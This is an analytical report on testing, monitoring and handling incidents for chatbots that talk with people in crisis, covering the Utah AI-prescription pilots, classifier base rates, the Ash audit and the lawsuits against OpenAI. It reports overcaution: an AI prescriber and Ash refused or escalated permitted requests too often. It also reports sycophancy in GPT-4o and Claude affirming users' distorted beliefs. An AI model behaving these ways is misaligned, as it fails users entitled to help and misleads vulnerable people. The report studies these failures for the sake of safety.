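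These changes are sensible, but the account is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check how the company applies them. The promise to act on testers' impressions is probably the most important and the hardest to keep, because a delay has obvious drawbacks and a comment like "felt slightly off" is easy to dismiss. A team could make such impressions harder to dismiss by asking testers to write down whether they would launch, and why, before they see any scores.

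### Who can stop a launch, and what to write down

OpenAI's account of the decision reads "we decided to launch" and doesn't identify who had final authority. Plaintiffs suing the company have also claimed that it shortened safety testing. Whether or not that is true, a developer can protect itself if, before testing starts, it names one person who can stop the launch. That person should see the failed conversations as well as the scores, and shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch date. If anyone overrules them, the developer should record who did so and why.

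The record should also list the failures the team knows about and has decided to accept, so that the people who monitor the product can more easily tell a known weakness from a new one. Each entry needs a typical example, an estimated rate, the reason for accepting the failure, any protection in place, and the result that would make the company withdraw the product. Anthropic's September system card publishes part of this information by describing faults that remained at launch. A private record should also name whoever accepted the remaining risk.

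### Staged release

Staged release means opening a product to larger and larger groups of users, with checks between stages. It limits how many people a missed fault can hurt. OpenAI's two-day release of the GPT-4o update left little time for checks, and the problem became clear only after the release was complete.

Small release stages are good at finding common faults, but they include few people in danger. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a stage with 10,000 users includes about 15 of them. Even if the system handles all 15 conversations well, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%. To observe 3,000 such conversations in a week, a stage would need about two million users, more than many companies have. Developers therefore still need to test the system on simulated crises before the first stage.

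Utah is running one of the clearest public examples of staged release. The state can temporarily relax rules for companies that want to try AI in regulated work. In the first of several medical pilots, an AI system from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The system asks about side effects, other medicines and allergies, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe new drugs, change treatment plans or handle controlled substances.

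The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages, in which doctors check every prescription renewal beforehand, then every renewal afterwards, then only a sample. A second company, Legion, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medication such as antidepressants. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot, started by Nolla Health in September 2026, that goes further by having AI issue first prescriptions for acne creams.

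| Pilot | Doctor checks before issue | Doctor checks afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample, monthly |
| Nolla, first acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Sample, weekly |

Legion's pilot is the only one with published pass marks. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The AI must also pass a case to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure at each stage, such as agreement with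 doctors and requests for human review, but the list includes no pass marks.

Seven months after it started, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations.

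Neither figure would meet Legion's 98% threshold, and the 97% is generous because a second doctor could turn a disagreement into an approval, but nobody rechecked the approvals. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. However, according to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. If so, a 98% threshold may require more agreement than two doctors could reach. The state could settle this by having two doctors review the same sample independently and basing the threshold on how often they agree.

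Doctors also considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated on clinical grounds. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the 91% figure comes from the cautious version, so a less cautious one would have to go through the first stage itself.

About three months into the pilot, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, which the office judged unlikely to harm typical users. Even if all 1,250 patients in the first two stages avoid serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 400, by the rule of three.

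Not everyone thinks the first stage should have started. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), arguing that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. The board is only advisory, but the AI office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so in Utah it is at least clear who can stop the pilot.

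The state's argument is reasonable for the first stage, but it doesn't show that the later stages are safe, when the AI acts before a doctor reviews its decision. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A later check can catch a wrong renewal before the patient has taken many doses. It would be much less useful for a chatbot that talks to people in crisis, where a review the next morning could be too late. Fierce Healthcare also describes the second stage as a check of only 10% of cases, which would be far weaker than the agreement's review of every case.

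### Changes that call for new tests

A release decision applies to one version of a product. IMDA recommends periodically rerunning a small part of the original tests, adding test cases when users report unforeseen problems, and repeating the same tests after any significant change. Its examples of significant changes include a different model, a new system prompt and a new way of interacting with the product.

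A new model needs the full set of tests, including tests of whole conversations, because every reply may change. This also applies to a small company whose supplier replaces the model behind an API. Even if the company hasn't changed its own code, its old test results no longer show what its users will get.

Teams can easily underestimate the effect of new instructions because writing them takes only minutes. Claude Fable 5.1 did far better in conversations about suicide and self-harm with Claude.ai's system prompt than without it, and a careless edit could presumably undo much of that gain. The prompt also slightly increased over-refusal, so the new tests should cover over-refusal as well as unsafe responses. For an emergency change, such as OpenAI's Sunday night fix, a team can run the hard-gate cases first and the rest over the following days.

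Memory lets a chatbot use details from earlier conversations. Suppose the person who lost their job had mentioned feeling hopeless a week earlier. That would be a much better reason to withhold the guidebook fact, but a chatbot with access to it might also treat every later message as a sign of crisis or repeat the person's gloomy view of themselves. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Testers can give the same message to accounts with different histories and compare the replies.

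Voice creates problems that a transcript doesn't show. A listener can't scroll back to a phone number, and the system may mishear a quiet or tearful speaker. The top model on DistressBench typically replies with 747 words, which take about five minutes to read aloud. People in the MIT and OpenAI trial talked for longer when ChatGPT had a voice, so test conversations need to be longer too. Graders should listen to at least some recordings, since a sentence that looks kind on the page can sound brisk or falsely cheerful.

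The final tests have to run on the exact combination of model, prompt and features, such as memory, that users will get. A team that tests each new part separately hasn't tested the product it plans to release. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial until the company combined them.

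## Monitoring conversations after release

A company monitors a live chatbot's conversations to try to help people in immediate danger, and to learn how often such conversations occur and how well the chatbot handles them. Helping someone requires a decision within minutes, while a reliable count can take a month. Both tasks usually start with the same classifiers, and both are hard because these conversations are so rare.

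### One conversation through a live system

Suppose the person who lost their job writes to ChatGPT late at night that their family would be better off without them. Automated tools check the message. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these tools include classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, and they look at the user's behavior as well as the text.

The first responses happen inside the chat, where the model should reply with sympathy and point the person to a helpline. If the person was using a less careful model, ChatGPT can also transfer the conversation to a safer one, a practice OpenAI had introduced by October 2025. This doesn't require anyone at the company to read the conversation, and a mistaken transfer does little more than change the tone of the replies.

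If the signs are serious enough, trained staff read the conversation in context. If a teenager's account is linked to their parents', staff can notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, without showing them the conversation. If an adult has named a trusted contact, staff can notify that person.

The trusted contact has to accept an invitation within a week, so the feature mainly helps people who set it up before a crisis. Setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026).

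Suppose the person had told ChatGPT a week earlier, in a separate chat, that they felt hopeless. They then open a new chat and ask only the guidebook question. A classifier run only on the new chat has nothing to flag. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model trained for the task writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation, and ChatGPT uses the note later only if it bears on a serious safety concern. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They are separate from ChatGPT's ordinary memory, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time.

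In OpenAI's tests of risk spread across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat harmless questions as dangerous for as long as the note lasts.

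### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

Anthropic's published process is simpler and involves fewer people. It relies on the crisis banner on Claude.ai. The banner's helplines come from ThroughLine, a company with a verified network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The table's Anthropic column is based mainly on Anthropic's December 2025 account.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude.ai) |
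|---|---|---|
| In the chat | Helplines, transfer to a safer model | Crisis banner with helplines |
| Across chats | Safety summaries | None described |
| Notice to family or friends | Parents of linked teenagers, trusted contacts | None described |
| Users under 18 | Teen mode and parental controls | Not allowed, and confirmed minors lose their accounts |

Anthropic therefore has fewer ways to reach someone who ignores the banner, but also fewer ways to expose someone by mistake. Its age rule won't keep out every teenager in distress, because some will give a false age. In December 2025 its classifiers flagged users who said in a conversation that they were under 18, and the company was developing another to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

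OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported users to the police over possible violence. OpenAI's policy is to notify law enforcement when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. Staff first investigate using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. A case can qualify even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't break the referrals down by country, type of threat or outcome, or give an earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The public evidence about Anthropic's reporting is a single case. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude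 about violent ideas.

The person who lost their job threatens nobody else. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. The following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that this could change for young people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to the police. OpenAI's April 2026 policy mentions police only for harm to others, so the August 2025 statement remains its clearest on self-harm referrals.

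### Do the alerts arrive?

Outsiders can test an alert system by creating accounts and acting out a crisis. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, did this after OpenAI launched its mode for teenagers in August 2026. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and that no alert arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

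Accounts are a better unit than prompts for measuring alerts, because a parent needs only one alert about a crisis. Two alerts in 450 prompts may therefore make the system look worse than it is. But no alerts on a dozen accounts is still a poor result. If the system sent an alert in half of such cases, the chance of getting none on twelve accounts would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002).

The classifier may have missed the messages, reviewers may have judged them not acute or not genuine, or the accounts may not have been linked properly. An outside tester can't tell which of these happened, but OpenAI could by tracing each test account through its own records. Tom Siegel, who leads the institute, told NPR that for now the institute recommends that teenagers don't use ChatGPT (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

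### Counting rare events

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how often three kinds of sensitive conversation occur in a week. The last column converts each share of users into a number of people for a product with a million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700 |
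| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,500 |

The three groups overlap, so their total is between 1,500 and 3,700 people per million. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Counting users by the broader definition would give a higher number.

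A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same people had such conversations every week, and nearly 8% if they were different people each week and the user base were otherwise stable. The actual share is presumably in between, and a company could find it by counting distinct accounts over a longer period.

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, and that small differences in method can have large effects when events are so rare. For example, if a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity is run on a million users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, it flags 1.141% of all the users, more than seven times the true share. The company can correct this with the formula for grader errors, but only if it knows the specificity. If it assumes a specificity of 98.9%, just a tenth of a percentage point too low,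 the corrected estimate is 0.04% instead of 0.15%. If it assumes 99.1%, the estimate is 0.26%.

### Why most alarms are false

The same calculation determines what reviewers find when they open the flagged conversations. Of the million users, 1,500 are at risk and 998,500 are not:

true alarms = 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425

false alarms = 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

positive predictive value = 1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

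Seven of every eight flags are wrong, and the classifier still misses 75 people. If the specificity were 99.9%, false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and the positive predictive value would rise to about 59%. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% would catch the 75 people it misses but would barely change the positive predictive value, which would be 13%.

Using two classifiers in a row can raise specificity. The mental health app Ash, made by Slingshot AI, first runs a fast program that catches as much as possible, then has a slower language model check what it caught. Suppose the second check keeps 95% of the true alarms in the example and removes 90% of the false ones. That leaves 1,354 true and about 1,000 false alarms, so 58% of flags are right, but the second check misses another 71 people. The gain would be smaller if both programs tended to make the same mistakes.

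Reviewers also need time to read the flags. At five minutes per flag, 11,410 flags would occupy about 24 full-time reviewers for every million users, or 24,000 for a product with a billion users. OpenAI describes the reviewers for Trusted Contact as a small team. They could keep up only if few people enroll or if a conversation has to look much more serious to reach them than to trigger a helpline.

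Finding at-risk users the classifier missed is the hardest part, because a random sample of users contains so few of them. Sampling flagged and unflagged users separately is more efficient. Suppose clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 flagged users and confirm 125 cases, which suggests about 1,425 among all 11,410 flagged users. They then read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users and find no cases. By the rule of three, the 988,590 unflagged users could still include up to about 300 who are at risk. The classifier's sensitivity is then probably at least 80%, but establishing this requires clinicians to read the private conversations of 10,000 people who had given no sign of danger.

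### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed public check of this kind. Four of its six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth author's research.

Ash has two independent safeguards. The conversational model is trained to give crisis resources, such as the 988 lifeline in the United States, when it detects danger. A classifier that processes only the user's text can also trigger a banner, even if the model misses the risk. A conversation counts as a failure only if neither safeguard gives the user crisis resources.

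The team drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Each conversation had at least three messages. An automated grader checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists read each conversation that the grader had flagged but the live classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. The psychologists agreed 97% of the time.

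| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Grader runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the grader flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the live classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The live classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. This is good evidence for having two safeguards. In one conversation, a user explained a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm and levels of danger, then later wrote only in that code. The coded messages contained nothing the classifier could detect, but the model recognised their meaning and offered help.

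All three failures involved self-harm without confirmed suicidal intent. In one, the user made an ambiguous reference to self-harm at the very end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact a person but didn't give a helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources, though the user had received some a week earlier and received them again three days later. That user left feedback saying that the urge had passed. The team applied its rule strictly and correctly in counting all three as failures, but the third case shows how narrow the rule is, since it tests whether Ash gave a helpline number and not how well Ash otherwise responded.

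Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%, using every conversation the grader flagged. But psychologists found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 264 of those 800, so these people didn't need crisis resources. Without them the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%, and it would be higher if any of the cases the classifier caught were not genuine. Among the 80 cases that the classifier missed, the model failed in 3.75%. All three rates are low, but they cover different sets of conversations, and the published rate is the lowest.

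They also leave out anything the grader missed. To look for such cases, clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the grader's or classifier's results. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The grader had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, and Ash had given crisis resources in every case.

Six cases are too few to conclude much. The grader's measured sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The team's bound, that fewer than 0.5% of conversations end in a missed case, is correct but less reassuring than it sounds. Only about 1% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a system that failed half of those people would also meet it. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 39% among the people who need help. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take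 about 60 cases without a failure, or about 6,000 random conversations.

ChatGPT would be harder to audit in this way. At a prevalence of 0.15%, finding 60 cases would take about 40,000 random conversations. Only about 15% of the same grader's flags would be correct, compared with 55% (6 of 11) on Ash.

The audit also measured only one of the two opposite errors. In a separate part of the study, the team questioned the model through an API, and it directly answered the least risky factual questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, only about 5% of the time. GPT-5 always answered them. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that the model's low rate could reflect either sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. A live audit could help settle this by also counting users who asked a harmless question and didn't get an answer.

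### Studying conversations in bulk

Classifiers detect only what they were built to detect. To find unexpected patterns, a company has to look at what users talk about in general, ideally without staff reading their chats. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024).

Clio first uses a language model to write a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Another program groups similar summaries, and a language model then names and describes each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few conversations or accounts, and a further automated check looks for any private information that remains. Analysts then see a map of topics, such as "help with an eviction notice", and how common each one is.

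Clio is useful for checking classifiers. When Anthropic compared Clio's groups with its safety flags, it found groups of harmless conversations that had been flagged, such as those of job seekers asking for help with their own résumés. But Clio hides small groups to protect privacy, so it is poorly suited to finding a handful of missed crises. For example, if ten people in danger each talked about something different, Clio would not show them as a group.

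In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), a study that used a similar approach to look for subtler harm. Models classified about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations by whether they could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The team called this "disempowerment potential". Severe potential occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some examples, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or wrote whole messages to a partner that the user apparently sent unchanged.

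The word "potential" matters because the researchers could usually see only the conversation, not what happened afterwards. The false-alarm problem applies here too. If a grader wrongly marked just one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as severe, false alarms alone would produce a rate higher than 1 in 1,300. The examples are therefore stronger evidence than the exact rates.

Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, when thumbs-up ratings helped make the model too agreeable. A company that monitors its product mainly through user satisfaction could easily mistake such harm for an improvement.

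### Telling a real change from a change in the measurement

A change in a rate from one month to the next is often called drift. The chatbot or its users may have changed, or the company may have started counting differently. In the Ash audit, the number of flagged conversations fell 61% in three months, from 576 to 224. Nearly all of the drop came from a stricter rule for flagging, which the team adopted because psychologists couldn't keep up with the September volume. Of the 576 conversations flagged in September, 318 were flagged in only one or two of the four runs. Excluding those leaves 258, and the difference between 258 and 224 could easily be due to chance.

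Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But they measured this in conversations that users had chosen to rate, so the increase could reflect changes in who leaves feedback, what they use Claude for, or how Claude behaves.

Monitoring figures can change because the users, the chatbot or the measuring tools have changed, and a company can take steps to separate these causes. Whenever it replaces a classifier, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and report both figures. It can also keep a set of old conversations with clinicians' verdicts and regrade them every month. If the scores on that set move, the grader has changed, since the conversations are the same. It can send the same test messages to the live product every day to see whether the chatbot has changed.

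Small companies also have too few cases to detect changes from week to week. An app with 10,000 weekly users and a prevalence of 0.15% would expect about 15 people at risk in a week, but the count would vary between roughly 7 and 23 by chance alone. The company couldn't detect a one-third rise in prevalence from a single week's count. It has to combine several months of data or rely more on reading individual cases, and it will notice a bad update later than OpenAI would.

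### Detection and privacy

Better detection usually means examining more private conversations. In the worked example, for every person at risk, staff who review every flag also read the conversations of seven people who are not. Checking for missed cases adds thousands more conversations. Safety summaries catch danger that builds up over days, but they require the company to keep notes about users' worst moments. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians also breach confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, but that chatbot users lack protections equivalent to those in American health privacy law. Users often don't know how long a company keeps what they disclose or whether it uses it for training.

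Stored conversations can also reach people the user didn't expect to read them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and another 28 emergency requests from governments. These figures don't include cases that OpenAI itself refers to the police.

A referral to law enforcement can have severe consequences before anyone has established what the user meant. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who was arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had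 encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. The referral may still have protected a child, but a company that sends any part of a conversation should send both sides of it.

Asking for consent avoids some of this conflict. Trusted Contact and the Ash audit both cover only people who agreed to take part. But those people may trust the company more than others, or be in a different state of mind, so a failure rate measured on them may not hold for everyone else. Someone who feels like a burden may also have nobody they want to name as a trusted contact.

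A company can also require stronger evidence for letting a staff member open a conversation or messaging a relative than for showing a banner. Logging access, deleting data soon and removing names before clinicians read a sample would reduce the harm of monitoring the many conversations that turn out to be innocent.

Safety partly depends on privacy, because monitoring can detect only what people are willing to write. If users believe that a chatbot will call their parents or the police, some of those in danger will stop mentioning it, just as some people already avoid helplines. The company's estimate of how many users are in danger would then fall, and the company could mistake the drop for progress.

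## Handling incidents and meeting legal duties

Companies learn of some cases their monitoring missed through a relative's email, a clinician's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. They then have to find out what went wrong and keep it from happening to someone else. They increasingly have legal duties too, although the main American laws on companion chatbots require them to have a written plan but not to tell anyone when a user comes to harm.

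### From a report to a fix

Suppose the person who lost their job survives a suicide attempt. Their sister finds the chat on a shared laptop and emails the company two screenshots.

Her email first has to reach someone who can act on it. She has no account, and a support desk set up for billing problems may send her an automatic reply. According to Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm, the company has internal procedures for concerns raised by users or third parties like her, which include judging how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't give an address for such reports or promise a response time.

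Companies and families may later disagree about when a report arrived. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation on April 8 and suspended the account that day, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs, but these orders don't settle the dispute about dates. A dated receipt for every report would help both sides. A company can't believe every report, since an abusive ex-partner could pose as a worried relative to find out what someone has written, but it can usually act on a warning without revealing anything from the chat.

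Next, someone ranks the report by how severe the harm is, whether it is continuing and how many other users might get the same reply. The sister's email ranks high on all three. A wrong eviction deadline seems less severe, but if the tenant has to respond to the court by Friday, the company needs to correct the answer today. Teams often rank reports wrongly when they go by the number of complaints. An annoying change of tone can bring thousands of complaints in a day, while a dangerous reply may bring one, months later, from somebody who has never used the product.

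The company then has to preserve the records. The screenshots show two replies, but not the model version, the system prompt, what the product remembered from earlier chats, the classifier's scores or whether a banner appeared. Routine deletion may soon remove some of those records. The company also needs to keep a working copy of the model so engineers can rerun the conversation. It should keep only records relevant to the case, since keeping every user's chats in case of a lawsuit would break its privacy promises to other users.

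To find the cause, engineers replay the conversation up to the bad reply and change one part at a time, for example by switching off memory or restoring last month's system prompt. By the rule of three, they need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 2% of the time. A report that the fault couldn't be reproduced therefore means little unless it gives the number of runs. Replaying can show why the chatbot wrote the reply, but not whether the reply led to the attempt.

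The quickest fix is usually to add a line to the system prompt or lower a classifier threshold, then retrain the model later. A common mistake is to address only the reported wording. A filter for the exact phrase in the sister's screenshots would miss someone who expresses the same thought differently. The team should therefore add several variations of the case to its test set, including a harmless one, and change the details so that nobody can recognise the original person. It should keep some of these variations from the engineers who write the fix. It should also search past conversations for the same failure, because the one the sister reported is probably not the only instance.

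Finally, the company has to answer the sister and notify other users who received the same reply, as well as companies that run the same model through the API. Lawyers may advise silence, since an apology can be used against the company in court. If the company follows that advice, the sister may get a form letter, and another company's app may keep running the faulty version for months.

### The California lawsuits

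Families who get no satisfactory answer can sue, and some of the best-known incidents have become public through lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and psychological injuries and that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o with limited safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025).

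On February 3, 2026, a judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve such cases so that one judge can manage them together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the petition, while Adam Raine's father and the bank that brought one of the other cases opposed it. The order is procedural and makes no finding about what ChatGPT did. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1, 2026; the families' claims were still allegations.

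One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, raised existential ideas unprompted and romanticised death. They also allege that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says he had no history of mental health problems.

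The case shows how long it can take outsiders to discover an incident. Lebanese investigators examined Mathias's devices, the family waited three months without information, and the suit came nearly six months after his death. An incident team would also need more than the transcript. Only OpenAI's records could show whether a classifier flagged the messages in March, whether the company had identified the user as a teenager, or whether a reviewer read anything.

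The complaint also implies that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation. Some clinicians would dispute that standard, since ending a conversation during a crisis may do harm. If a court found fault simply because ChatGPT kept talking, companies might go back to having chatbots give a helpline number and end the conversation. A ruling on how ChatGPT continued the conversation would be more useful to testers.

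OpenAI disputes the claims against it, arguing in the Raine case that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, according to Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) asked people to reserve judgment while the facts emerged in court and announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

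A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, while the families call it a product whose design put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. Under strict product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, while a claim over a service usually requires proof of carelessness. If OpenAI wins this point, the cases will probably depend more on whether it tested and monitored ChatGPT with reasonable care, and its internal test records could become key evidence.

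The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often ChatGPT causes harm. Most families never see the chats or find a lawyer, so 33 could be far too low. But a death after conversations with ChatGPT doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At roughly the world average suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 80,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Each case therefore depends on what the chatbot wrote and what else was happening in the person's life.

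Public incident trackers can present allegations as findings. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. In its entry on the November suits, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025), the AI-written summary correctly attributes the claims to the plaintiffs. But the explanation below it describes ChatGPT's use as "directly linked to multiple suicides", which no court had found. Such trackers are useful for finding cases to turn into tests, but anyone counting harms should go back to the original documents.

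The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The suits also cite dangerous medical advice, insufficient testing and safeguards that users can easily get around. A company that publishes a high test score should therefore state what the test covered, because a state could later quote the score as a misleading promise.

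Other suits concern physical illness and the law. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs' blood vessels. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a person who had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, reports that the insurer accuses OpenAI of abuse of process and practising law without a licence. The alleged victim in this case is the user's opponent in the dispute, and none of the tests of legal answers covers harm to opponents.

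### What three states require

California, New York and Utah passed the first American laws aimed at chatbots that offer company or emotional support. They differ in whom they cover and who can enforce them:

| Law | Main duty | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Keep and publish a crisis protocol that includes referrals to crisis services | January 1, 2026 | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
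| New York, companion law | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to crisis services | November 5, 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day, in a case brought by the attorney general |
| Utah, mental health chatbot law | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and limit advertising and the sale of users' data | May 7, 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation |

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts some video game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots used only for customer service, productivity work or technical help. Alaska's probate assistant would probably qualify for a similar exemption because it only explains court procedure.

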